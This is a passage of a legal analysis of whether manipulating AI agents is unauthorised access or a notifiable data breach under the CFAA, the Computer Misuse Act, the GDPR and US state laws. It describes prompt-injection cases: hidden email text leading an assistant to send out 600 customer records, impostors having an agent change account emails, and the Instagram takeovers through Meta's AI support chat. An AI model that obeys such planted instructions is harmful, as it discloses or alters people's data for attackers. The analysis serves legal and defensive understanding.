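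The executive order plainly covers a criminal who runs his own agent. A person who hijacks somebody else's agent arguably employs it too, but the order applies only where the access is already unlawful, and it does not define "unlawful". Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* confirms that the order creates no new offences. The order also does not require the victim of a manipulated agent to notify anyone.

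### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if he "causes a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data, or to enable someone else to secure it, knowing that the access is unauthorised. He does not have to enter the system himself. Securing access includes copying data, using it or having it output from the computer that holds it. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access of that kind and no consent from anyone who does.

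The emailer in Incident B fits this wording more easily than the CFAA's. He wrote the text to make a computer find customer records and send them out, and he knew the company had not agreed to this. Incident A may also fall under section 3, which covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair the reliability of data or is reckless about doing so.

His lawyer could argue that a company with a public email address consents to receiving email. The High Court considered a similar argument in DPP v Lennon (2006), after a teenager had flooded a former employer's server with messages. It accepted that the server's owner ordinarily consents to receiving email, but held that this consent did not cover messages sent to disrupt the system rather than to communicate. By the same reasoning, a company that invites enquiries does not consent to hidden commands for its assistant. The owner's consent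 in Lennon therefore depended on the sender's purpose, whereas Van Buren's purpose did not affect whether his access was authorised.

An older case, DPP v Bignell (1997), is more useful to the defence. Two police officers had a computer operator look up car registration details for private purposes. The facts resemble Van Buren's, and the High Court held that the officers had committed no section 1 offence. Two years later, in a case about an American Express employee who had accessed customer accounts outside her assigned work, the House of Lords criticised the High Court's reasoning in Bignell but thought the result was probably right. Lord Hobhouse suggested that the officers might merely have asked someone else to get the information, and that the operator had authority to answer police requests.

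The emailer gave instructions to software, which is a much more literal way of causing a computer to perform a function than asking a human operator, as the officers did. That makes it harder for him to say that he too merely asked. The operator was also supposed to answer police officers, whereas no sensible company authorises its assistant to send customer records to strangers. The impostors in Incident A can somewhat more plausibly say they were making the kind of request the agent exists to handle. They would still struggle to show that they believed their access was authorised, since each had to pretend to be someone else to get it.

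### Two insurance cases about deception

Courts have also had to distinguish hacking from deception in disputes over computer fraud insurance. Two cases decided under New York law are especially similar to the manipulation of an AI agent, though neither involves AI.

Universal American, a health insurer, let medical providers submit claims directly to its computer system, which paid most of them without human review. It lost more than $18 million to claims for care that nobody had received. Its policy with National Union covered losses resulting directly from a fraudulent "entry of Electronic Data or Computer Program" into its system, or a fraudulent change to data within it. Universal American argued that false claims were fraudulent entries.

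New York's highest court rejected that argument in Universal American v. National Union (2015). It read "fraudulent" as describing how someone gets data into the system, not whether the data are true. The policy therefore covered losses from unauthorised access, but not losses from false information that authorised users submitted.

The court in Medidata v. Federal Insurance (2018) reached the opposite result. In 2014, an employee in Medidata's finance department received emails that appeared to come from the company's president, asking for help with a confidential acquisition. The senders had added code that made Medidata's email system display the president's name, email address and photograph. The employee prepared a transfer, two executives approved it, and the company sent about $4.8 million to the fraudsters.

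Medidata's policy covered fraudulent entry of data into its computer system and fraudulent changes to data elements or program logic. Medidata conceded that nobody had hacked it in the usual sense. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, still upheld judgment in its favour, because the fraudsters' code was a fraudulent entry of data and had changed what the email system displayed. The insurer also argued that the loss was indirect because Medidata's own staff had sent the money. The court held that the staff's actions did not break the chain of causation, because they had acted on the fraudsters' instructions. The decision is a summary order, so it does not bind later courts.

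Incident C looks more like Universal American's loss, because the outsider tells a payments agent something false through an ordinary channel and the system processes it as designed. Incident B looks more like Medidata's, because the hidden text interferes with how the assistant works. This distinction is hard to apply to language models, which take in facts and commands as the same kind of text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel-refund email, which falsely says that a department head has approved the payment, could count as false content under the Universal American decision or as an attack on the system under the Medidata decision. An insurance policy with different wording could avoid the problem.

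### Why these answers do not settle a notification duty

A hacking prosecution depends on what the outsider did and knew. Courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and the panel in Amazon v. Perplexity applied that rule even though Amazon's claim was civil. Breach notification laws, by contrast, are meant to inform regulators or people whose data may be at risk. Those people face much the same danger in Incident B whether or not the emailer is guilty under the CFAA. EU data protection regulators, for example, treat a call-centre worker's disclosure to an impostor as a personal data breach without first deciding whether the caller committed a hacking offence.

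A crime does not always create a duty to notify under data protection law. The outsider in Incident C probably committed wire fraud, but he took no personal data. Some US state breach statutes refer to unauthorised access or acquisition, and a company could cite Van Buren when arguing about what those words mean. But a court would have to read them within the state's own definition, and the Supreme Court's concern in that case about turning ordinary computer users into criminals has little bearing on a duty to notify.

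The organisation also can't wait for a court. Amazon took about nine months to get from its complaint to an appeals ruling on the single word "accesses", while a notification deadline may be only days away. The organisation may have to file an insurance claim in the same period, and if it tells its insurer that an outsider broke into its system, it will find it difficult to tell a regulator that every access was authorised.

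## Deciding whether it is a personal data breach in the EU and the UK

Under EU and UK data protection law, a duty to report depends on whether there was a personal data breach. Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines this as "a breach of security leading to" one of several kinds of harm to personal data. The UK kept this wording in its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU.

The listed harms are defined by outcome, and a manipulated agent can easily cause most of them. The words "breach of security" are harder to apply, because a company can argue that an agent with valid access made a mistake but did not breach security.

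### Article 4(12), phrase by phrase

The definition covers only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. The customers' email addresses in Incident A and the customer records in Incident B clearly qualify. Incident C involves no personal data, so it falls outside these rules. The rules also don't bind the woman in Incident D, because the GDPR exempts what private people do for purely personal or household purposes. The company behind her browser agent may still have duties.

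The harms are destruction, loss and alteration of the data, and unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national regulators agree on how to read the law, explains these terms in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). It sorts breaches into the engineers' categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and accepts that one incident can fall into several.

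Incident A is an integrity breach and possibly a confidentiality breach. It is probably also an availability breach if the real customer can no longer log in. Incident B is a confidentiality breach. It may also count as a "loss", which the EDPB interprets to include data that still exist but that the company no longer controls.

The harm can be "accidental or unlawful", so it makes no difference whether the agent or anyone at the company meant to cause it.

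"Unauthorised" is easier to apply here than under the hacking laws. The EDPB's example of unauthorised or unlawful processing is disclosure to recipients "who are not authorised to receive (or access) the data", so the test is whether the recipient was authorised. In Incident B, the disclosure was unauthorised because the stranger had no permission to receive the 600 records, even though the assistant had permission to read them.

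"Leading to" requires a causal link between the breach of security and the harm. In Incident B, the planted email and the tool calls that followed it would normally supply that link.

The GDPR does not define the remaining element, a "breach of security". The EDPB calls a personal data breach a type of security incident, and adds in a footnote that such incidents include both attacks from outside and "incidents from internal processing that breach security principles". A breach therefore doesn't require an intruder, but the footnote is slightly circular because it doesn't explain when an internal incident breaches those principles. The best guide is Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR, which requires a company to protect personal data against "unauthorised or unlawful processing" and against accidental loss, destruction or damage. If security includes protection against unauthorised processing, an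 outsider who gets an agent to hand over customer records has defeated that security.

The EDPB's guidelines do not bind courts, but the regulators who agreed them decide whether to fine a company. The guidelines no longer have formal force in the UK, though the ICO still considers them potentially helpful. The ICO's own general guidance gives similar examples of breaches, including alteration of personal data without permission and accidental actions by the company.

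### Case 17, the caller who changed a client's email address

A separate EDPB document, Guidelines 01/2021, analyses 18 typical incidents. Case 17 is very similar to Incident A, with a human in place of the agent.

Someone phones the contact centre of a telecommunications company, poses as a client and asks the company to send that client's billing information to a new email address. The worker asks for certain personal details, as the company's procedure requires. The caller correctly gives the client's tax number and postal address, and the worker makes the change. The procedure doesn't include a message to the old email address. The next month the real client asks why no bill has arrived and denies having called. The company then realises it has been sending the bills to an impostor and reverses the change.

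Only one client is affected, but the EDPB considers the risk high. Billing data can reveal a person's habits and contacts, and could help a stalker. The impostor could also use the data to take over the client's account or get past identity checks at other organisations. The company must document the breach, notify the regulator and tell the client.

The EDPB also criticises the identity check for relying on facts that never change and that other people can find out. It suggests sending a confirmation request to the old contact address, or asking for information that appears only on previous bills.

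The EDPB puts Case 17 under the heading of social engineering and assesses the risk without explaining why the incident is a breach of security. It doesn't consider whether the worker had permission to change addresses, which he obviously had, or whether the caller broke a hacking law. Case 17 is therefore good evidence of how regulators will treat a deceived employee, but it contains no reasoning to answer a company that denies such an incident is a breach.

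### From a deceived employee to a deceived agent

Article 4(12) does not specify who or what must carry out the disclosure or alteration. In Case 17 the EDPB criticised the procedure, and a company that gives the same weak procedure to an agent has the same problem on a larger scale. In Incident A the agent changed 1,000 addresses, which would probably have taken many calls and several workers at a contact centre.

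An employee has a will of his own, whereas Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes an AI agent as a means of carrying out processing. If anything, this difference makes the company's position worse, because an employer can sometimes argue that a worker acted for his own ends but can hardly argue that about its software.

The comparison is weaker where the company had a sound procedure and the agent abandoned it. If the company had told the agent to send a code to the old address before every change, and an impostor persuaded the agent to skip that step, the EDPB's complaint about poor identity checks would not apply. The impostor's change to the customer's data would still be a breach, but the company could defend its security more easily. A regulator would probably reply that the code check belonged in the software, where the agent could not skip it.

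Case 17 is a weaker match for Incident B, because the emailer doesn't pretend to be a customer and a better identity check wouldn't have stopped him. The result in Case 18 of the same guidelines is closer. An attacker set up rules in a hypermarket chain's email accounts that forwarded any message containing words such as "invoice" to an outside address. The chain didn't notice for three months, and by then the attacker had received the names and wages of 89 employees and fuller salary details of 10 others. He was probably after money rather than personal data, but the EDPB still found a high risk and thought the chain should have told all 99 people instead of only the 10 it did tell.

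In Case 18 the attacker had got into the email accounts, probably through an infected email, so there was clearly a breach of security. The emailer in Incident B never gets into any account or system. Case 18 is therefore useful for judging the risk to the 600 customers, but it doesn't settle whether manipulating an assistant is a breach of security.

### The argument that a model's mistake is not a breach of security

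A company that wanted to avoid reporting Incident B could argue that not every unlawful disclosure is a personal data breach, because otherwise the words "breach of security" in Article 4(12) would add nothing. For example, a retailer that deliberately sells its customer list without a legal basis discloses data unlawfully, but its security has not failed. The EDPB also accepts that planned maintenance is not a breach of security, even though it makes data temporarily unavailable.

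The company would then describe Incident B the same way, saying that every permission was valid and the model simply made a bad decision about an email. On this view, the company may have processed data unlawfully, and a regulator could investigate and fine it for that, but it had no breach to notify.

The comparison with the retailer fails because the retailer chose to disclose the data. In Incident B, an outsider got the records out against the company's wishes, and most people use "security" to mean preventing that.

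The argument is also hard to reconcile with the EDPB's examples of simple mistakes. In Case 16 of Guidelines 01/2021, an insurer's envelope-packing machine has a mechanical fault and puts two policyholders' letters in one envelope. One of them receives the other's name, address, date of birth, vehicle registration number and insurance rates. No attacker is involved and no employee makes a mistake, yet the EDPB treats the event as a personal data breach that the insurer must report to the regulator. It is hard to see why an agent that sends 600 records to a stranger should be treated differently.

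The argument is stronger when data never reach the wrong person and no record changes. An agent might infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant and use this to choose advertisements. That may well be unlawful, but it isn't obviously a breach of security. The AEPD draws a similar line by listing excessive use of data, wrong inferences and "personal data breaches" as separate things that can go wrong if a company doesn't control an agent's reasoning.

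Some errors are hard to classify. If an agent invents an address for a customer and overwrites the correct one, the error could count as either an accidental alteration or inaccurate data, which a different part of the GDPR covers. Incidents A and B are much easier to classify because an outsider was involved.

### Meta's stored passwords

An Irish decision from 2024 is the best test of the "no breach of security" argument, because Meta made a version of it and lost. The regulator's *Summary of Decision of the Data Protection Commission* (2024) describes the facts. In January 2019 Meta discovered that it had accidentally stored the passwords of tens of millions of EU users of Facebook Lite, a smaller version of the Facebook app, in readable form on its internal systems. Changes to its own code had caused this. Meta decided that this was not a personal data breach and did not inform the regulator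 until 21 March.

The regulator (the DPC) disagreed. It found a breach of security because the storage went against Meta's own policy and recognised industry standards, and because staff could have linked passwords to accounts. It also found unauthorised disclosure, since employees could read the passwords, and a loss of data, since Meta had lost control of passwords it didn't know it was storing. Meta had found no evidence that anyone had abused the passwords.

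The company in Incident B has a much weaker case than Meta did, because its data actually left the company and reached someone hostile. If the company had a rule against sending customer records to strangers, the assistant broke it, much as Meta's software broke the rule on passwords. Lacking such a rule would not excuse the company, because the DPC also looked at industry standards. Those standards are less settled for agents than for passwords, so the company would have some room to argue, but limiting an agent to the access it needs is already common advice.

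The decision has limits as a precedent. *DPC Adopts Broad Interpretation of Definition of “Personal Data Breach”*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson, reports that Meta appealed, partly on the ground that the DPC had misread the definition. If Meta wins, data might not count as disclosed merely because staff could have read them. That would matter to a company whose agent posted customer data in an internal channel that nobody opened, but it would probably not help the company in Incident B.

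The DPC's approach is also somewhat stricter than one of the EDPB's examples. In that example, a web hosting company finds an error in its code that lets any user see any other user's account details. The EDPB says that without evidence that anyone exploited the error, a notifiable breach may not have occurred, although the affected clients should probably record it. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, is closer to this example than to Meta's passwords, which employees could already read. To obtain a customer's files through EchoLeak, someone would first have had to send a malicious email.

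### The EU Court's ruling in C-340/21

In 2019 hackers got into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published the personal data of millions of people. One of those people sued for compensation, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice answered questions about the case (C-340/21).

The Court held that unauthorised disclosure by outsiders does not in itself prove that an organisation's security measures were inadequate. National courts must examine the actual measures, and the organisation must prove that they were appropriate. The GDPR requires security that suits the risk, but it does not require organisations to prevent every breach.

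The Court separated the question of whether there was a breach from the question of whether security was adequate. It took for granted that there had been a breach in Bulgaria and then considered whether the agency was at fault. A company with excellent safeguards can therefore still have a personal data breach to report, and reporting one is not an admission that its safeguards were poor. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring the label "model error".

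The ruling does not directly decide whether manipulating an agent is a breach of security, because the Bulgarian hackers had plainly broken in and nobody asked the Court about deception. UK courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

The Court also held that an organisation can avoid paying compensation only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Fear that criminals may misuse the data can count as damage. The 600 customers in Incident B might therefore have a claim even if the stranger never uses their records, provided they can prove that they have this fear and that the company broke the GDPR.

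### What regulators have said about agents

The Spanish and UK regulators both discussed attacks on agents in 2026, but they said much more about preventing the attacks than about reporting them.

Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, dates the Spanish guidance to 18 February 2026. The AEPD divides threats into those arising from authorised and unauthorised processing, and puts prompt injection in the unauthorised group. That group includes attacks that misuse "the legitimate user's permissions and tokens", so the AEPD does not think a valid credential makes the processing authorised. According to a footnote, a hostile customer may have permission to use the agent but not to attack it.

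The same group includes what the AEPD calls social engineering aimed at AI, in which an attacker tells the agent that it has full permission or that a matter is urgent. The law firm Freshfields points out that several of the listed threats need no technical vulnerability, because the attacker exploits the agent's normal ability to follow instructions. This makes it harder for a company to argue that its security held because nothing in its software was broken.

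The AEPD's groups, however, are a way of listing threats, not a ruling on Article 4(12). Its "unauthorised processing" covers any collection, access, use or disclosure without a legal basis, consent or express authorisation, which is wider than a personal data breach. The AEPD also mentions, in the authorised group, that breaches can result from an agent's faulty reasoning. The guidance therefore doesn't support the claim that every prompt injection is a breach, or that only attacks can cause one.

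For security, the AEPD's guidance recommends the "Rule of 2", under which an agent should never combine all three of the following: unchecked input, access to sensitive information, and the ability to act without human supervision. Its example is an agent that automatically answers email, which is very similar to the assistant in Incident B. The company in Incident B allowed its agent all three, and the company in Incident A most likely did too. A regulator could use this as evidence that their security measures were inadequate under Article 32, the GDPR's main provision on security.

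The AEPD's list of governance measures includes connecting agents to an organisation's existing procedures for incidents and personal data breaches, but it doesn't specify when a successful injection becomes notifiable.

In a January 2026 report, the UK's ICO says that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It lists new cyber security threats among the risks and criticises systems that have no way to secure access or to monitor and stop an agent's activity. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, the ICO also warns that attackers may manipulate an agent's reasoning or poison its memory, and that assistants with access to someone's messages, calendar and accounts may increase the risk of data breaches. The ICO states in the report that it is not guidance or "formal regulatory expectations".

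The ICO's May 2026 blog post on AI-powered threats is also mostly about security. It tells organisations to limit access, watch for unusual data transfers and test an incident response plan that makes clear whom to contact. It doesn't explain when organisations must report an incident involving a hijacked agent. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the January report's action points include contracts that settle who is responsible for managing a breach, which is a separate question from when a breach is notifiable.

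A company whose agent was manipulated therefore has to use the general notification rules, which are reasonably clear once it accepts that there was a breach.

### When the company must tell the regulator and the customers

The GDPR sets two thresholds for reporting a personal data breach. Under Article 33, a company must notify the regulator unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. The UK GDPR has the same thresholds, with the ICO as the regulator.

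Three of the EDPB's worked examples show the difference:

- In Case 15, the organiser of a language course emails a list of 15 participants to the wrong people and immediately asks them to delete it. The list shows names, email addresses and two cases of lactose intolerance. The organiser only has to record the breach.
- The insurer in Case 16 has to notify the regulator about the wrongly packed letter, but does not have to tell the policyholder.
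- In Case 14, a public employment office attaches the details of more than 60,000 jobseekers, including social security numbers, to an email. It has to notify the regulator and tell the jobseekers.

The EDPB tells companies to weigh how likely harm is and how severe it would be. They should look at the type of breach, the sensitivity and amount of the data, how easily someone could identify the people affected, and whether those people are vulnerable. For some kinds of data, such as data about health or religion, they should assume that harm is likely. The number of people affected matters, but a breach can be serious even if it affects only one person, as in Case 17.

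The risk also depends on who receives the data. If a company sends data by mistake to a supplier it knows well, it may be able to trust the supplier to delete them, which can remove the risk. The company in Incident B cannot do that, because it knows the recipient obtained the records by trickery, so it should notify the regulator whatever the records contain. Whether it must also tell the 600 customers depends on whether the contents create a high risk to them. Names and email addresses alone might not, although they would if the company were a debt adviser or a clinic. Bank details or copies of identity documents almost certainly would.

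Incident A will usually involve a high risk, since each impostor can take over an account. The main exception is when the company notices within minutes and restores the old addresses before anyone resets a password. Under Article 34, the company does not have to tell customers if it has acted so that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. It would still have to record the breach, and to notify the regulator unless it could show that any remaining risk was unlikely.

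The EDPB warns companies not to contact people through a channel that the breach has compromised. In Incident A, the email address on each customer's account now belongs to an impostor, so an automatic notice would go to the wrong person. The company needs the old addresses from a backup, or another way to reach its customers.

Finding no evidence of misuse doesn't help a company much. Meta told the DPC that its investigation had found no abuse of the passwords, and Matheson adds that the employees who could see them were bound by confidentiality agreements. The DPC still found that Meta could not reasonably have discounted the risk. Many deployers keep poor records of what their agents read and sent, so they are even less able to rule out harm.

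A company has to document every personal data breach, including those it doesn't need to report. Meta kept no such record because it thought there had been no breach. It was fined €91 million, of which €8 million was for the missing record, €8 million for failing to notify, and €75 million for inadequate security. A company that decides its agent merely made an error should therefore write down its reasons at the time. If it is unsure, the EDPB advises it to notify, and there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

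### The EDPB's draft notification form

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026) is a draft common form for these reports, which the EDPB adopted for public consultation on 8 June 2026. Its field for the nature of the incident offers 23 specific answers, ranging from ransomware to lost paper files, plus "to be determined" and "other". None of them mentions an AI agent or prompt injection.

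These are the answers that would fit best:

| Field | Incident A | Incident B |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the breach | Integrity, and confidentiality if an impostor saw account details | Confidentiality |
| Type of breach | Data altered, with evidence of illegal use once an impostor exploits the change | Data exfiltrated or disclosed |
| Nature of the incident | "Phishing / social engineering" or "Unauthorised data modification" | "Data exfiltration / unauthorised extraction of personal data" |
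| Cause | External malicious | External malicious |
| Result of the risk assessment | Usually high risk | Risk or high risk, depending on the records |

"Phishing / social engineering" fits Incident A well, because the impostors lied about who they were. It fits Incident B less well, though a hidden instruction in an email is similar to phishing. A company could also consider the answer for an exploited security vulnerability, but the form limits that answer to known flaws and "zero days", meaning flaws that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. A language model's general tendency to follow text it reads is not clearly either of these.

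Several other answers would be misleading, though they may seem to fit. "Abuse of access privileges by employee" reflects that the agent used access it already had, but wrongly implies that an employee was dishonest. "Personal data sent by mistake" and "Technical malfunction" would fit an agent that went wrong by itself. For Incident B, choosing them would obscure the attacker's role, particularly if the company also gave the cause as internal and non-malicious. The company should choose either of these only after it has looked for an outside instruction and found none. If it doesn't know yet, it can file an incomplete notification and mark the cause "to be determined".

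A company can explain on the form that an outsider manipulated its agent. One mandatory field is for a further description of the incident, including its root cause if possible, and another is for the software involved. But a regulator that counted only the ticked boxes could not tell how many breaches happened this way.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the notification rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. A company would have to notify the regulator only if a breach was likely to result in a high risk, which is already the threshold for telling the people affected. It would have 96 hours instead of 72, and would file its report through a single EU portal. The proposal does not change the definition of a personal data breach in Article 4(12), so it would not affect whether a manipulated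 agent has caused one.

The changes need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, and they were still a proposal when the EDPB adopted its draft form in June 2026. The form follows the existing rules. It requires an explanation for reports made after 72 hours and has a separate answer for a risk that is not high. A company should keep to the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold unless it has confirmed that an amendment is in force.

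If the proposal became law as drafted, companies would still have to report most versions of Incident A, because the EDPB found a high risk in Case 17. They might not have to report Incident B if the records contained only names and email addresses. The proposal would not change the UK GDPR, so a company with customers in both the UK and the EU could have to report the same email to the ICO but not to any EU regulator.

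## Deciding whether US state breach laws apply

The United States has no general federal breach law comparable to the GDPR. Federal rules cover some sectors, such as health care and finance, but for most companies the duty to tell people about a breach comes from state law. All fifty states have a breach law, and these laws cover far less information than the GDPR because each protects only the types of data it lists. If an agent sends a stranger 600 customers' names and order histories, the company has a personal data breach under the GDPR but probably nothing to report in California, New York or Maine.

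### The order of questions

A company should first check where the affected people live, because its duty to notify depends mainly on that and not on where it keeps its servers. An incident involving customers across the country can fall under dozens of statutes with different thresholds. As the California Attorney General explains, a company that sends a breach notice to more than 500 Californians must also give that office a sample copy. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this rule dates to 2012, and a recent amendment requires the company to submit the copy within 15 days of notifying the residents. New York sets no minimum number of affected residents for notifying its attorney general. If 450 of the customers in Incident B live in California and 150 in New York, and both states' laws require notice, the company has to tell New York's attorney general but not California's.

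The next step is to check whether the statute lists the type of data involved. This is often quick and ends many inquiries, so it makes sense to do it before arguing about whether anything was "unauthorized". If the data are listed, the company has to work out whether the outsider acquired them or only saw them, since some statutes cover only acquisition. It can then look for exceptions and for a harm test, which excuses a company from notifying people when misuse is unlikely.

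### How California, New York and Maine define a breach

California law defines a breach as an "unauthorized acquisition" of computerised data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information, according to the current text on the legal database Counsel Stack. New York's definition also covers access, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 899-AA — Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information*. Maine's covers "unauthorized acquisition, release or use", according to the Maine Legislature's *§1347. Definitions*.

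The states also differ on whether the duty to notify depends on harm. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California*, California has no harm test. Under the Maine Legislature's *§1348. Security breach notice requirements*, most businesses must investigate and then notify residents if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible.

| | California | New York | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|
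| What must happen to the data | Acquisition | Access or acquisition | Acquisition, release or use |
| Login details on the list | Username or email address, with a password or security question and answer | Same as California | Account passwords, PINs or other access codes |
| Medical information on the list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm test | None | Only for inadvertent disclosure by authorised people | Misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible |
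| Usual limit for telling residents | 30 days from discovery | 30 days from discovery | 30 days from knowing of the breach and its scope |

Suppose an outsider manipulates an AI support agent into showing him a customer's Social Security number in a chat window. In New York that counts as access, because the statute treats signs that someone viewed the information as evidence of access. In Maine the agent has released the number. A company in California could argue that seeing the number is not acquiring it, but that argument is weak because the outsider can copy the number down and his device probably keeps the chat.

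Changes to data fit these laws less well. California's definition covers damage to the integrity of personal information only when it results from an unauthorised acquisition, and an outsider who gets an agent to corrupt a record without learning anything from it has not acquired any information. New York treats alteration as a sign of access, and in Maine it might count as use. Under the GDPR, alteration is itself a personal data breach.

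None of the three definitions requires anyone to break into a system, so they depend mainly on the outcome. A company could still use the word "unauthorized" to argue about method, with some room to say that its agent had permission to open the records and send email. But California's duty applies when an "unauthorized person" acquires the data, and the stranger now has them. New York's definition also includes access or acquisition "without valid authorization", which fits an outsider who got permission only by lying.

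Maine has the most explicit law on access gained by deception. It defines an unauthorised person to include anyone who gets access "by fraud, misrepresentation, subterfuge or similar deceptive practices". The term appears in the notice rules for information brokers, which are companies that sell personal records, and for suppliers that hold data for someone else, but not in the state's definition of a breach. Still, it would be odd for a court to decide that a lie makes access unauthorised at an information broker but that the same lie does not at a shop.

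Van Buren is a particularly weak argument for the company in Maine, where even the state's own hacking law treats use of a computer beyond the owner's consent as unauthorised (FindLaw, *Maine Revised Statutes Title 17-A. Maine Criminal Code § 431. Definitions*, 2025).

There is also some evidence that Californian legislators don't think a breach needs an intruder. *SB 446* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that introduced the 30-day deadline, discusses a leak at the insurer Blue Shield of California. Blue Shield had deliberately shared website usage data with Google for advertising, but for three years it also accidentally shared health information, affecting 4.7 million members. The committee called this "not just a data breach, but a profound breach of trust". A court would give this remark little weight because the bill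 was about deadlines.

### ChoicePoint, where the fraudsters had accounts

State breach laws became common after fraudsters obtained personal records from ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, without hacking anything. ChoicePoint sold such records to insurers, employers and other businesses. The fraudsters posed as small businesses and applied for accounts, which ChoicePoint approved. They then logged in with their own valid credentials and retrieved names, addresses and Social Security numbers.

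In February 2005 ChoicePoint began notifying about 35,000 people in California, then the only state with a general breach notification law. Attorneys general in other states objected that their residents had not been notified, and ChoicePoint extended the notices to the rest of the country. The company sent these notices even though the incident was fraud and not a hack, as its security chief complained to the press.

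The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later counted more than 163,000 affected people and at least 800 cases of identity theft. In 2006 ChoicePoint agreed to pay $10 million in civil penalties and $5 million to compensate consumers. The FTC criticised ChoicePoint's checks on new customers. Some applicants had given commercial mail drops as their business addresses, and some had sent applications for supposedly separate companies from public fax machines.

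The ChoicePoint case is a useful precedent against a company that argues every login was valid. The fraudsters had their own credentials, unlike the outsiders in Incidents A and B, and ChoicePoint still treated the event as notifiable under California's "unauthorized acquisition" wording. But the precedent is more practical than legal, because the FTC brought its case under federal credit reporting and consumer protection law, and the settlement did not require a court to interpret California's breach statute.

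Maine passed its first breach law later in 2005. The original text, in Justia's *2005 Maine Code* (2005), covered only information brokers such as ChoicePoint. Legislators later extended it to other businesses and added "release or use" to the definition of a breach. Unlike other companies, brokers must still notify residents whenever an unauthorised person has acquired their data, even if misuse is unlikely.

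### The exception for an "employee or agent"

All three states exempt the good-faith acquisition of data by an "employee or agent" acting for the business. New York's exemption also covers access, and Maine's also covers release and use. Without the exemption, a business might have to send breach notices because a clerk opened the wrong customer's file. A company whose AI agent has leaked data might argue that the word "agent" covers it.

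None of the three statutes defines "agent". In ordinary US law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and owes them duties. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. "Good faith" describes a state of mind, and pairing "agent" with "employee" suggests that legislators were thinking of people. The federal law on electronic signatures has a separate term, "electronic agent", for software that acts without human review. California and Maine both cite that law in their rules on electronic notices, but neither state uses the term in its good-faith exception.

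The company could fairly reply that it makes no sense to excuse a clerk for opening a file and not the software that replaced the clerk. But it doesn't need the exception when an agent opens a customer's file to answer that customer's question. The company is using its own data through its own tool, so no unauthorised person has acquired anything.

The exception does not apply in Incident B, even if a court accepts that software can be an agent. It requires that the data not be further disclosed without authorisation, and the assistant sent the data to a stranger. The stranger's acquisition of the data is also a separate event, which the exception does not cover because he is neither an employee nor an agent of the company.

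Maine's version is a little harder to deal with because it also exempts good-faith "release". An employee who gives data to a convincing impostor releases it in good faith, and the condition only rules out "further unauthorized disclosure to another person". Read literally, the exemption might excuse the company as long as the impostor keeps the data to himself. But a legislature that classed people who get data by fraud as unauthorised can't have intended that. It is more sensible to read the exemption as covering the employee's release but not the impostor's acquisition, which would then be a breach by itself.

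The good-faith exception is more useful when the data stay inside the company. In Meta's March 2026 incident, engineers could open user data they were not cleared to see. If an engineer had done so in good faith while working, the exception could have covered him as a human employee. It fits less well if a planted instruction makes an AI assistant collect customer records and a mail filter then blocks the outgoing email, because the assistant was acting for the attacker's purposes, not the company's. In that case, the company's better defence is that nobody outside saw or received anything.

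New York has another exception, for inadvertent disclosures by "persons" authorized to access the data. The company must reasonably conclude that the disclosure is unlikely to lead to misuse or financial harm, or to emotional harm if it involved login details. It must keep that conclusion in writing for five years and, if more than 500 New Yorkers are affected, send it to the attorney general within ten days. The exception might help a company whose agent emails a file to the wrong supplier, if a court reads "persons" to include a company acting through software. It doesn't help in Incident B, because a company can't reasonably conclude that someone who tricked its assistant into sending customer records is unlikely to misuse them.

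### Meta's notice about the Instagram takeovers

The Instagram takeovers of spring 2026 are the closest real case to Incident A, and Meta reported them to state attorneys general. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, a video on Telegram showed how they worked. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear near the account owner's home. He requested a password reset, opened a chat with Meta's AI support assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which he used to set a new password.

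The attackers defaced the Obama White House account with pro-Iranian images. They also boasted of taking short account names with a total resale value of more than $500,000. SecurityWeek reports that the cosmetics chain Sephora was also a victim.

Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The takeovers began on 17 April, and Meta discovered them 44 days later, on 31 May. Meta chose "Other" as the type of breach. Maine's form also offers "External system breach (hacking)" and "Inadvertent disclosure", so Meta avoided describing the event as either a hack or a leak. It left blank the field for the kinds of personal information the attackers acquired.

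Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users in the state, says the assistant was part of High Touch Support, an account recovery tool. A locked-out user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account, so it sent reset links to whatever address the person in the chat supplied.

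Meta calls its count of 20,225 users an upper bound, although this week in security reported it as "at least 20,225 people". The count covers users whose password someone reset through the tool, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Some of them may have been recovering their own accounts.

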